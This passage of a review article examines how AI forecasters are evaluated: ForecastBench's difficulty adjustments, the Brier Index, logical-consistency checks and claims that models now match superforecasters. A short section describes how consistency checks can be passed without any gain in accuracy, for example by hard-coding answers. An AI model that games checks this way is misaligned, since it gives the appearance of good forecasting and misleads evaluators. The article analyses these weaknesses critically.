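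The method needs some forecasters to answer questions from more than one set. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 on questions from 2024, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.04 on questions from 2025. The method then places the new model 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same question.

That conclusion holds only if the old model was as good in 2025 as in 2024. If its knowledge had gone out of date and that made it 0.02 worse, the new model's real advantage over it was 0.02, and the superforecasters should be 0.01 ahead instead. As Dominus notes, ForecastBench reduces this risk by excluding models more than a year past their training cutoff from its difficulty estimates. It also gives models the latest value of each data series, which should help older models keep up. But small errors can build up over a chain of models. Good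 Judgment objects that the comparison is extrapolated rather than head-to-head, and the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that it becomes less reliable over time.

### How well the market measures difficulty

Using the market's error to adjust for difficulty avoids the chain of models and removes some luck. If an event with a 5% chance happens, the market and the forecaster both score badly, and subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the effect of the surprise. The adjustment is fair as long as a forecaster's advantage or disadvantage relative to the market is the same on easy and hard questions.

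Subtracting the market's squared error from a forecaster's fully adjusts for question difficulty only if the two errors rise by the same amount. Dominus checked this on 423,396 resolved market forecasts and found that when the market's squared error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. A forecaster whose questions happened to have 0.10 more market error would therefore look about 0.033 better after the adjustment, without being any more skilled. That is nearly twice the superforecasters' whole lead over the market, which is 0.0173.

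Part of this pattern is probably mechanical, because the market's error on a question depends on the outcome as well as on how hard the question was. A forecaster who is less confident than the market loses less whenever the market is badly wrong. Dominus therefore also sorted questions by how close the price was to 50%, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The average forecaster again did relatively better where the market was less certain. The spread between the extreme groups was 0.035 for the average forecaster, but only 0.013 among the 90 strongest entries. When Dominus corrected for the superforecasters' mix of questions, their score changed by just 0.0006, so the flaw doesn't seem to have affected that comparison.

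The Forecasting Research Institute tested the method in simulations, where it knew every forecaster's true skill. Dominus reports that the ranking by difficulty-adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. In some scenarios, the institute deliberately made different questions hard for the market and for the forecasters. These results are good evidence that adjusting for difficulty improves the ranking, but they can't show that real questions behave like the simulated ones. Even with a correlation of 0.91, forecasters of similar skill could be ranked in the wrong order.

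### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published its scores on a different scale, the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, uses the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score at the time as an example. That score, 0.086, gives an index of 70.6, the same as for someone who said 70.6% for every event that happened and 29.4% for every event that didn't. The index isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of 51.

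The original post stated that the index, like the Brier score, is strictly proper. A reader pointed out that this was wrong, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a correction. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the distance between forecast and outcome in percentage points. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 100% gives an expected index of 70, compared with 58 for an honest forecast of 70%. The mistake doesn't affect the leaderboard's order, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

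The square root changes the size of the gaps between scores. Improving a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.19 raises the index by 1.1 points, but an improvement from 0.06 to 0.05 raises it by 2.1 points. The square root also affects trend lines. When Kučinskas and colleagues switched from Brier scores to the index, their projected date for models to match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, although the models' and superforecasters' forecasts had not changed.

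### Why an unchanged record lost 4.7 points

The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts since July 2024 and their old ones had not become less accurate.

What changed was the average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back to everyone's score. Dominus traced the fall to a 36.9% rise in this figure as more questions resolved, including harder ones that the superforecasters never answered:

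| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' difference from the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of all resolved market questions | 0.0562 | 0.0769 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0389 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The first row comes from the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, on which the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003. (One of the 57 resolved in July, which could have moved the difference very slightly.)

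On any one day, ForecastBench adds the same amount to every entry, so the rise doesn't affect the order of the leaderboard. However, the rise does make the gaps look smaller. In April the superforecasters were 4.0 index points above a forecaster who copied the market's price on the due date. In August the gap was 3.3 points, although the forecasts were the same.

An index from April therefore shouldn't be compared with one from August. A model that scored 78 in August would be ahead of the superforecasters, even though they scored 80.3 in April. The difference from the market doesn't have this problem, and Dominus recommends quoting it instead.

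Even within a single day, the index looks more precise than the evidence supports. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reproduces the leaderboard of 20 April, where the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions, with a 95% interval of 76.3 to 85.8. That score came from 56 resolved questions but had the same weight in their overall result as their score on 521 dataset questions.

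## Checking forecasts for logical consistency before outcomes are known

All the scores described so far need outcomes, and some outcomes are years away. But logical inconsistencies can be found immediately. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, at least one number must be wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

If the model treated its probabilities as fair prices, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sold it both tickets would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 either way, so the model would always lose 10 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which states that a forecaster is safe from Dutch books if and only if its probabilities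 obey the rules of probability.

A program can write related questions and check within minutes whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. Outcomes cannot leak to the model while the events are still in the future. Past events can distort the result, because a model that had memorized every outcome would answer 0% or 100% each time and look perfectly consistent.

### Ten rules

The most thorough test of this kind is in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from Paleka's paper on leaks in backtests. It started with 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles, all resolved between May and August 2024. GPT-4o turned these into sets of related questions, and another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relationship.

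Each set tests one rule. In the table, P, Q and R are events, and Pr is the probability that the model gives.

| Rule | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Negation | Pr(P) + Pr(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Pr(P) is at most Pr(Q) |
| And-or | Pr(P) + Pr(Q) = Pr(P or Q) + Pr(P and Q) |
| And | Pr(P and Q) is at most the smaller of Pr(P) and Pr(Q), and at least Pr(P) + Pr(Q) − 1 |
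| Or | Pr(P or Q) is at least the larger of Pr(P) and Pr(Q), and at most their sum |
| But | Pr(P or Q) = Pr(P) + Pr(Q but not P) |
| Conditional | Pr(P) × Pr(Q if P) = Pr(P and Q) |
| Double conditional | Pr(P) × Pr(Q if P) × Pr(R if P and Q) = Pr(all three) |
| Expected evidence | Pr(P) = Pr(P if Q) × Pr(Q) + Pr(P if not Q) × Pr(not Q) |

One set of questions for the last rule combines whether the space industry's annual revenue would pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027 with whether the Democrats would win the House in 2026. If a model gives the Democrats a 50% chance of winning, and gives the industry a 30% chance of passing $1 trillion if they win and a 20% chance if they don't, its overall forecast for the industry has to be 25% to be consistent.

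Random pairs of events would produce silly questions, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given that Sri Lanka grows more rice. Paleka and colleagues therefore had a model rate 2,000 combinations for relevance and kept the top 200 for each rule.

### Two ways to measure a violation

Forecasts are noisy, so a pair that adds up to 101% shouldn't count as a serious failure. The arbitrage measure asks how much money a trader could be sure of making from the forecasts. At fixed prices, the trader could repeat a Dutch book forever, so Paleka and colleagues imagine a market where prices move with each trade. A trader who moves a price from f to p earns ln(p) − ln(f) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. The violation V is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee across the set, whatever happens. For a forecast a for an event and b for its negation,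 this works out to

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With forecasts of 60% and 50%, the trader does best by pushing the prices to about 55% and 45%. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.086 on the first question and gains 0.096 on the second, for a profit of 0.010, and the profit is the same if it doesn't happen. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation, so these forecasts narrowly qualify, while forecasts of 50% and 51% give a profit of only 0.0001.

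The frequentist measure instead asks whether random error could explain the mismatch. It imagines an honest forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. For the negation rule, the measure is

v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))

plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A set fails if v is above 0.129, which such a forecaster would exceed about 1% of the time. The 60% and 50% pair scores 0.143.

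Both measures penalize the same gap more heavily near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points less than 100%, but their arbitrage violation is 0.057, nearly six times as large. The larger penalty seems right, since the second forecast implies a 99% chance of something the first puts at only 89%.

### What the models of 2024 got wrong

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, several of them both with and without instructions to reason step by step. The models answered each question separately and without web search. Here are the arbitrage results for OpenAI's o1-mini, which was one of the best reasoning models at the time, and the correlation between violations and Brier scores across all the forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

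| Rule | o1-mini's violations, market questions | o1-mini's violations, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, market | Correlation with Brier score, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
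| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The violation rates for different rules aren't comparable, because some rules are easier to satisfy by chance. Two random numbers are in the right order for the consequence rule half the time, but they almost never add up to exactly 100%, as the negation rule requires. Still, o1-mini broke the negation rule on more than half of the pairs, each time by at least as much as in the 60% and 50% example.

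Paleka and colleagues also combined each forecaster's violations of all ten rules into a single score. The correlation between that score and the Brier score was 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. With the frequentist measure, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. These results are encouraging, but they come from only 14 forecasters on the market questions and 12 on the news questions, many of them versions of the same model. Even if the 12 were independent, a correlation of 0.49 would have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. The results for single rules are even less reliable. On market questions, the correlation for the expected evidence rule is 0.20 with one measure and 0.77 with the other, although both measures use the same forecasts.

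Better models may also just be better at everything, including consistency and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues checked this with MMLU, a general exam for language models, whose error rates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Consistency correlated somewhat more strongly with those scores than the exam did. But a developer usually wants to know whether a change to one model improved its forecasts, and a correlation across models of very different ability is poor evidence that consistency can measure that.

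The conditional rules look the most promising, plausibly because a forecaster can't pass them by answering 50% to everything. That strategy passes seven of the ten rules, failing only "but" and the two conditional ones. On the news questions, those three rules had the highest correlations with accuracy.

### Newer models, in one conversation and in many

Tests from 2025 and 2026 use different rules and measures, so their rates can't be compared directly with o1-mini's. But they show that newer models can be very consistent when shown the related questions.

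Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built 30 sets of related questions from ForecastBench, ten for each of three consistency rules, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and the older Qwen 2.5. When the models answered each question in a separate chat, they broke the rule in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the related questions were in one chat, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of the sets and Gemma in one of the 30. Apparently, the models can apply the rules but need their other answers in the same chat to do so.

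Kotawala (2026) gives an extreme example of the inconsistency that can result from asking about each outcome separately. Four outcomes, exactly one of which had to occur, received probabilities of 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%, which add up to 250% instead of 100%.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 14 related questions about a stock's return the next day. Their measure keeps prices fixed but limits the total stake to 1. It equals the smallest amount x such that the whole set of forecasts can be made consistent without moving any of them by more than x. It averaged 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

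The models were in nearly the same order on consistency as on accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some models' training data also ran past the dates of the questions, and any outcomes learned from that data would have improved both consistency and accuracy, which could have strengthened the correlation.

GPT-OSS-120B's consistency also depended on details of the prompt. It became almost perfectly consistent when all 14 questions were in the same prompt. It became less consistent when the prompt included a news headline about the company, or a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning. The worst irrelevant remarks, such as a user's uninformed guess of "around 70%", made the inconsistency about ten times larger. Randomness wasn't the main cause, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs.

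Giving a model web search doesn't make its forecasts consistent either. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Its probabilities for an event and its negation should have added up to 100%, but the totals were off by about 22 percentage points (a root-mean-square average, which gives large misses extra weight).

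### Making forecasts consistent

The trader's final prices are a consistent set of forecasts, so Paleka and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4o mini's original forecasts with them, repeating the adjustment up to four times. Violations of the negation rule fell from 43% of pairs to 9% on the news questions. But accuracy didn't reliably improve, and neither did consistency on rules they hadn't adjusted for. By their estimate, four rounds with all ten rules would cost about $2,500 per question, even with a small model.

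Chandak and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B during training for accurate forecasts, not consistent ones, then applied the ten consistency rules to its forecasts on questions that resolve by 2028. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" rule, but rose on the negation rule. Training for accuracy therefore seems to improve consistency somewhat, though not on every rule.

Yuan and colleagues had more success at improving both. They trained a small model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning on a group of related questions and produce new forecasts. They also tried simpler methods and versions with parts removed:

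| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum-to-100% rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for inconsistency in training | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest adjustment that makes the set consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
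| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its own forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

Negative numbers in the table are improvements. The full method improves both accuracy and consistency, as Yuan and colleagues say, but the table suggests that consistency contributed little to the accuracy. Removing either the penalty for inconsistency or the related questions made no significant difference to the Brier score. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the improvement in Brier score, while the forecasts stayed nearly as consistent.

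### How much error an inconsistency proves

An inconsistent pair of forecasts is wrong whatever happens, but the provable error can be small. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening could change these to 55% and 45%. That would lower the average Brier score on the two questions (lower is better) from 0.205 to 0.2025 if the event happens, and from 0.305 to 0.3025 if it doesn't. In general, if the sum of the two probabilities differs from 100% by g, splitting the correction evenly lowers the average score by g²/4.

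For GPT-5.1's forecasts in the test by Yuan and colleagues, that guaranteed improvement is about 0.012, only 7% of the forecasts' average Brier score on the questions and their negations. Checking forecasts against the negation rule can't reveal the rest of the error, which includes all of the model's mistakes about the events themselves.

The guarantee also applies only to the pair of forecasts as a whole. Yuan and colleagues imagine a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second probability can't be higher than the first, and moving both to 45% makes them consistent. But if 40% was the right answer to the first question, the change makes that forecast worse.

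A forecaster can also be perfectly consistent and know nothing. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a system that answers questions with three possible answers by assigning a probability of one-third to each answer and two-thirds to its negation. This system passes every check in that study. Someone who is certain of one detailed and completely wrong picture of the future would satisfy all ten of Paleka and colleagues' rules.

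*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score for making the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, but it also had the worst Brier score. It scored 0.303, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Every model's consistency score was between 0.993 and 0.996, so DeepSeek-R1's lead was negligible and the check couldn't distinguish the best forecasters from the worst.

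### Passing the checks without forecasting better

A developer could satisfy the negation rule without any training by writing a program that recognises when a question negates an earlier one and subtracts the earlier answer from 100%. The last row of the table from Yuan and colleagues shows a similar result without any attempt to cheat. GPT-5.1 made its forecasts fully consistent, but they became less accurate.

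Paleka and colleagues warn that training a model directly on consistency could have this effect. As a defence, they propose an adversary, a second agent that writes new checks the forecaster is likely to fail. Asking the related questions in separate sessions, mixed in with unrelated ones, would also make shortcuts harder. Neither defence would detect a forecaster whose answers are logically consistent but wrong.

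The checks would be most valuable for long-range questions, which have no other quick test. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 sets of such questions, based on 900 that resolve by 2028. But their evidence that consistency correlates with accuracy comes from questions that resolved within a few months in 2024. If researchers save the models' forecasts now, the 2028 outcomes can help settle whether the correlation also holds over several years.

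## Language models against superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the main test that has compared language models with superforecasters by asking both about real events and waiting for the outcomes. All of its superforecaster scores come from forecasts made over nine days in July 2024, and its organisers compare every new model with those same forecasts.

### The July 2024 round

Karger and colleagues drew 200 questions from ForecastBench's set of 1,000 and gave them to two groups of people. The first was 500 members of the public, recruited through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person had an hour to answer 20 questions, and every question got at least 40 answers.

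The second group was 39 superforecasters, who started with 20 questions each and worked alone. About halfway through the nine days, the researchers let them see each other's forecasts and reasoning, discuss the questions and answer extra ones. At least three superforecasters answered each question, and on average eight did. For both groups, only the median forecast on each question counted.

Seventeen language models got the same questions, with several prompts. Some prompts included a number that ForecastBench had recorded ten days before the forecasts were due. For a dataset question, this was the latest value of the series. For a market question, it was the market price, or the crowd's forecast on platforms without trading. The human forecasters had these numbers too.

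These are the Brier scores (lower is better) for the two groups and three of the leading model runs:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the price | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, shown the price | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.128 |
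| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown the price | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Superforecasters led the best model by 0.026 overall (p < 0.001). The best model was about as good as the public. It did better than the public on dataset questions, but on market questions the public beat all the top-ranked models, including those given the market price.

Many of the market questions were still open when the paper came out, so Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on those questions by their squared distance from the platform's latest price. Prices usually get closer to the truth as a deadline approaches, but this method rewards agreeing with the crowd even when the crowd is wrong. The superforecasters' strong result has held up so far. Dominus found them still ahead of the market price on the 57 questions that had resolved by August 2026.

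This is still the only live comparison of superforecasters and models on the same ForecastBench questions. A later AI system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on questions that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews several such claims, finds no conclusive evidence in them that any bot equals a superforecaster, and calls for more live tests.

### How the gap closed

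In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The scores were adjusted because the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 had answered no questions in common. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd.

Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters' score was 68% lower than that, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.02 and beat GPT-4, a model two years older, by 0.03. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that continued, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

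Those models had worked from simple prompts without access to news. ForecastBench then opened to outside teams, who could use any tools. Bastani and colleagues report that the gap was 0.017 by January 2026. Two entries tied for second place behind the superforecasters. One, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used a preview of its Grok 4.20 model with web search and a programming tool, and averaged eight forecasts per question. The other, from the startup Cassi, used models to break each question into smaller ones, search for recent news and make separate forecasts, which another model then combined.

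The January post still projected that models would catch up in November 2026. In February, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on when AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports these figures and adds that many superforecasters who gave early dates didn't think the milestone would mean much.

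In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters and had "likely reached parity". The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

### Why a high p-value doesn't prove equality

Cassi's p-value means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed gap, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. So the data give no reason to think the two differ. But a test with too few questions will usually give a high p-value even when the difference is real.

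The results on market questions are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference between the superforecasters and Cassi's entry from May 2026. Dominus used ForecastBench's public data to calculate how much better than the market price each forecaster did. The superforecasters beat the price by 0.0173 (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354) and Cassi beat it by 0.0220 (0.0055 to 0.0403), so Cassi leads by about 0.005. Since the two answered different questions, their errors are roughly independent, and the intervals imply that Cassi could be anywhere from 0.020 behind to 0.029 ahead. A deficit of 0.020 would be as large as the whole gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025, which nobody described as parity.

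To support a claim of equality, researchers would choose a margin in advance, say 0.005, and show that the difference is smaller. The superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions. With errors as large as theirs, an 80% chance of success would require around 2,900 from each side, even if the two were exactly equal. Fewer would be enough if both sides answered the same questions.

The other p-values, around 0.15, are weak evidence that those systems are still slightly behind the superforecasters. The four results are also not independent evidence of parity, because they all use the same human forecasts. If the superforecasters did worse than usual by chance in July 2024, every system looks better than it should.

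The institute itself cautions that the intervals overlap substantially, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead. "Likely reached parity" is a reasonable guess from scores this close, but the p-values don't establish it.

### Dataset questions first, then market questions

The models first matched the superforecasters on the automatically generated half of the test. The Forecasting Research Institute dates this to May 2026, one month earlier than it had projected the previous October. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only these dataset questions. Until shortly before then, only one entry, from Google DeepMind, had done so. Entries from a company called Torchcast took the top three places.

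These 17 results are early, based on as few as 225 resolved questions each. The institute's analysis suggests that early rankings are fairly stable, but the answers available after ten days are all about the very near future, and many depend on the same week of weather and share prices.

The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events. In April 2026 the superforecasters were well ahead on these questions, with a Brier Index of 80.3 (higher is better) against 75.8 for the nearest AI entry, as Good Judgment pointed out. Cassi's system first passed the superforecasters on 29 June, and by August it led by 76.6 to 75.6. An anonymous entry had also passed them by July.

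Index values aren't comparable across months, so this comparison uses each entry's difference from the market price. The leading AI entry in April was about 0.002 worse than the price, and Cassi's entry in August was 0.022 better. That is an improvement of 0.024 in four months, when the best models had been improving on market questions by about 0.015 a year. Some of the improvement may be real, since Cassi had refined how its system gathers and organises information. But Cassi's entry also has one of the best scores among more than 500, and the top scores in a large, noisy field usually include some luck.

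The superforecasters had only one attempt, whereas language models can be evaluated many times. One superforecaster in the February survey had predicted that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment responded to the parity announcement within about a week. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it would lose business if customers decided a cheap AI system was as good. Its objections still deserve an answer, and the benchmark's organisers had already conceded some of them.

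The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which is that the human baseline dates from 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. On market questions, the comparison also assumes that prices were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If traders have become more accurate since then, perhaps by using AI themselves, Cassi faced a tougher standard than the superforecasters did, and the comparison understates its ability. Superforecasters may also have improved, and today they could use AI too.

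Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters were "working largely alone, with minimal updating". "Largely alone" is only half right, because the second stage of the experiment let them compare notes. If each of the 39 answered their 20 assigned questions, the assigned questions account for 780 answers, or about four per question. The average was eight, so roughly half the answers must have come from the group stage. But a few days of discussion in a newly formed group is much less than Good Judgment offers its clients, for whom a team revises forecasts as news arrives. Research from the original Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals.

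Neither the superforecasters nor the models could update their answers, so the result applies only to one-off forecasts. It doesn't show which would do better for a client who needs a probability revised every week for a year.

A reader of the October post by Bastani and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that the post compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. That was a fair point about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to the systems that reached parity, since Cassi's combines several models and xAI has described averaging eight forecasts.

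Good Judgment's most serious objection is to the choice of questions. Even the market half includes questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, that a forecaster can approach in much the same way as a dataset question. Good Judgment says it hasn't found models to be as good as superforecasters in its work for clients, but it admits that this is a small sample and gives no figures. So the objection limits the parity claim to the kinds of questions on ForecastBench, but it doesn't show that superforecasters would outperform models on others.

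Good Judgment also cited Metaculus, where professionals had led the bots "by a large margin". That result is out of date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead too small to distinguish from chance.

Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he now says they are close, citing the ForecastBench result and contests on Metaculus. He has also been working with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in AI forecasters doing well.

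### The price in the prompt

Each market question in ForecastBench's main tournament comes with the market price from ten days before the deadline. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can submit that price and do well, because prices are usually quite accurate.

GPT-4.5 nearly copied the market prices it was shown. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and those prices. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. They called this a shortcut that reveals little about the model's own ability. It also explained why GPT-4.5 led on market questions even though ForecastBench had tested several newer models.

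The January post by Bastani and colleagues described how Cassi used market prices. When Cassi's forecast differed a lot from the price, a model reviewed the disagreement and could change the forecast. The version with this step scored nearly 0.01 better than the version without it and was 0.017 behind the superforecasters, so the step closed about a third of the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters. Good Judgment therefore overstated a little when it wrote in July that nobody had explored whether the top systems were forecasting independently or just repackaging prices.

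Forecasters can fairly use the market price, since anyone making a real decision would check it. The superforecasters used it too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right", and another described moving toward a crowd that was more confident. But when everyone starts from the price, a good score can mostly reflect the traders' judgment. The way to measure what a forecaster adds is to compare the forecaster's score with the score the price alone would get.

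ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs from 30 runs. The models' median Brier Index on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. The price improved the typical score in 29 of the 30 runs.

Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the typical model started with a good forecast and made it slightly worse. This shows that an ordinary model's market score in the tournament is very weak evidence of how it would forecast an event that nobody is betting on. The result doesn't apply to systems like Cassi's, because these were plain models without web search, and many are now old.

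ForecastBench has a separate leaderboard for models that don't see the price. In October 2025 the best scores there were improving by 0.036 a year, more than twice as fast as in the tournament. This suggests that the models' own forecasts were getting better quickly, though from a low starting point. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire this leaderboard, which would remove the most direct public view of that progress.

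### Who does better than the price

Dominus published this analysis in August 2026 as a forum post under a pseudonym. The data are public and the post links to its code, so anyone can check the numbers.

The main calculation covers 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. For each one, Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times to see whether the entry's score was reliably better or worse than the market's. 442 entries scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

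The correction is necessary because, with hundreds of entries, some will look good by luck. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the price on an ordinary test. If none of the 90 had a real advantage, about two would look significantly better by chance. Two did, Cassi's entry from May 2026 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

Dominus argues that these two p-values are fair to read without the correction because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard from the beginning. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out in July because it topped the leaderboard. Dominus then tested Cassi on much the same results, and an entry picked for its high score will tend to pass a test based on that score. A fair test would use Cassi's forecasts on questions that resolved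 later.

Dominus also describes the 442 as scoring worse than the price they were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. Over 3,175 questions, the later price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084. A program that submitted the price it saw would score about 0.008 worse than the later price, and with enough questions it could count as one of the 442. Dominus also compared entries with the price forecasters actually saw, without a significance test, and found that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) did no better than copying that price.

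Even by the simpler count, most AI forecasters do poorly. The count also helps interpret the parity claim, since the superforecasters and Cassi's system are probably modestly better than the market price, and the data can't yet show which of them improves on it more.

A system can forecast close to the market price without copying it. About half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will give a similar probability on those. A system might also read the same news as the traders and reach the same conclusion. Among the 30 top entries, one anonymous system was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its questions and another on 58%. Copying is the most likely explanation for such frequent matches, but the teams haven't published their prompts. Some may have looked up a live price instead of using the one that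 ForecastBench supplied.

### Interest rates and Senate races

Good Judgment offers two other pieces of evidence that superforecasters can improve on a market. One is a Financial Times test, which Good Judgment summarises in its July reply. The test compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onward. The AI's part was a backtest, with controls to keep out later knowledge.

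By this account, the AI did about as well as the market. According to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong. Superforecasters had done better than the market. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% until it caught up.

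This example is weaker evidence than Good Judgment suggests. If the market was at 92%, forecasting 100% instead improved the Brier score by 0.006 when the Fed cut rates, and would have worsened it by 0.15 without a cut. The bolder forecast improves the expected score only if the true chance of a cut is above 96%, and we can't tell from one meeting whether it was. The Fed normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen. The test's finding about the AI is more informative, because it is consistent with ForecastBench's data on reliance on prices.

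The other comparison is more recent and has no AI in it. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scored both sides on 16 US Senate races, using forecasts from the day before the election. The superforecasters got 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. (These figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. A Republican win would have made them 0.108 and 0.130.)

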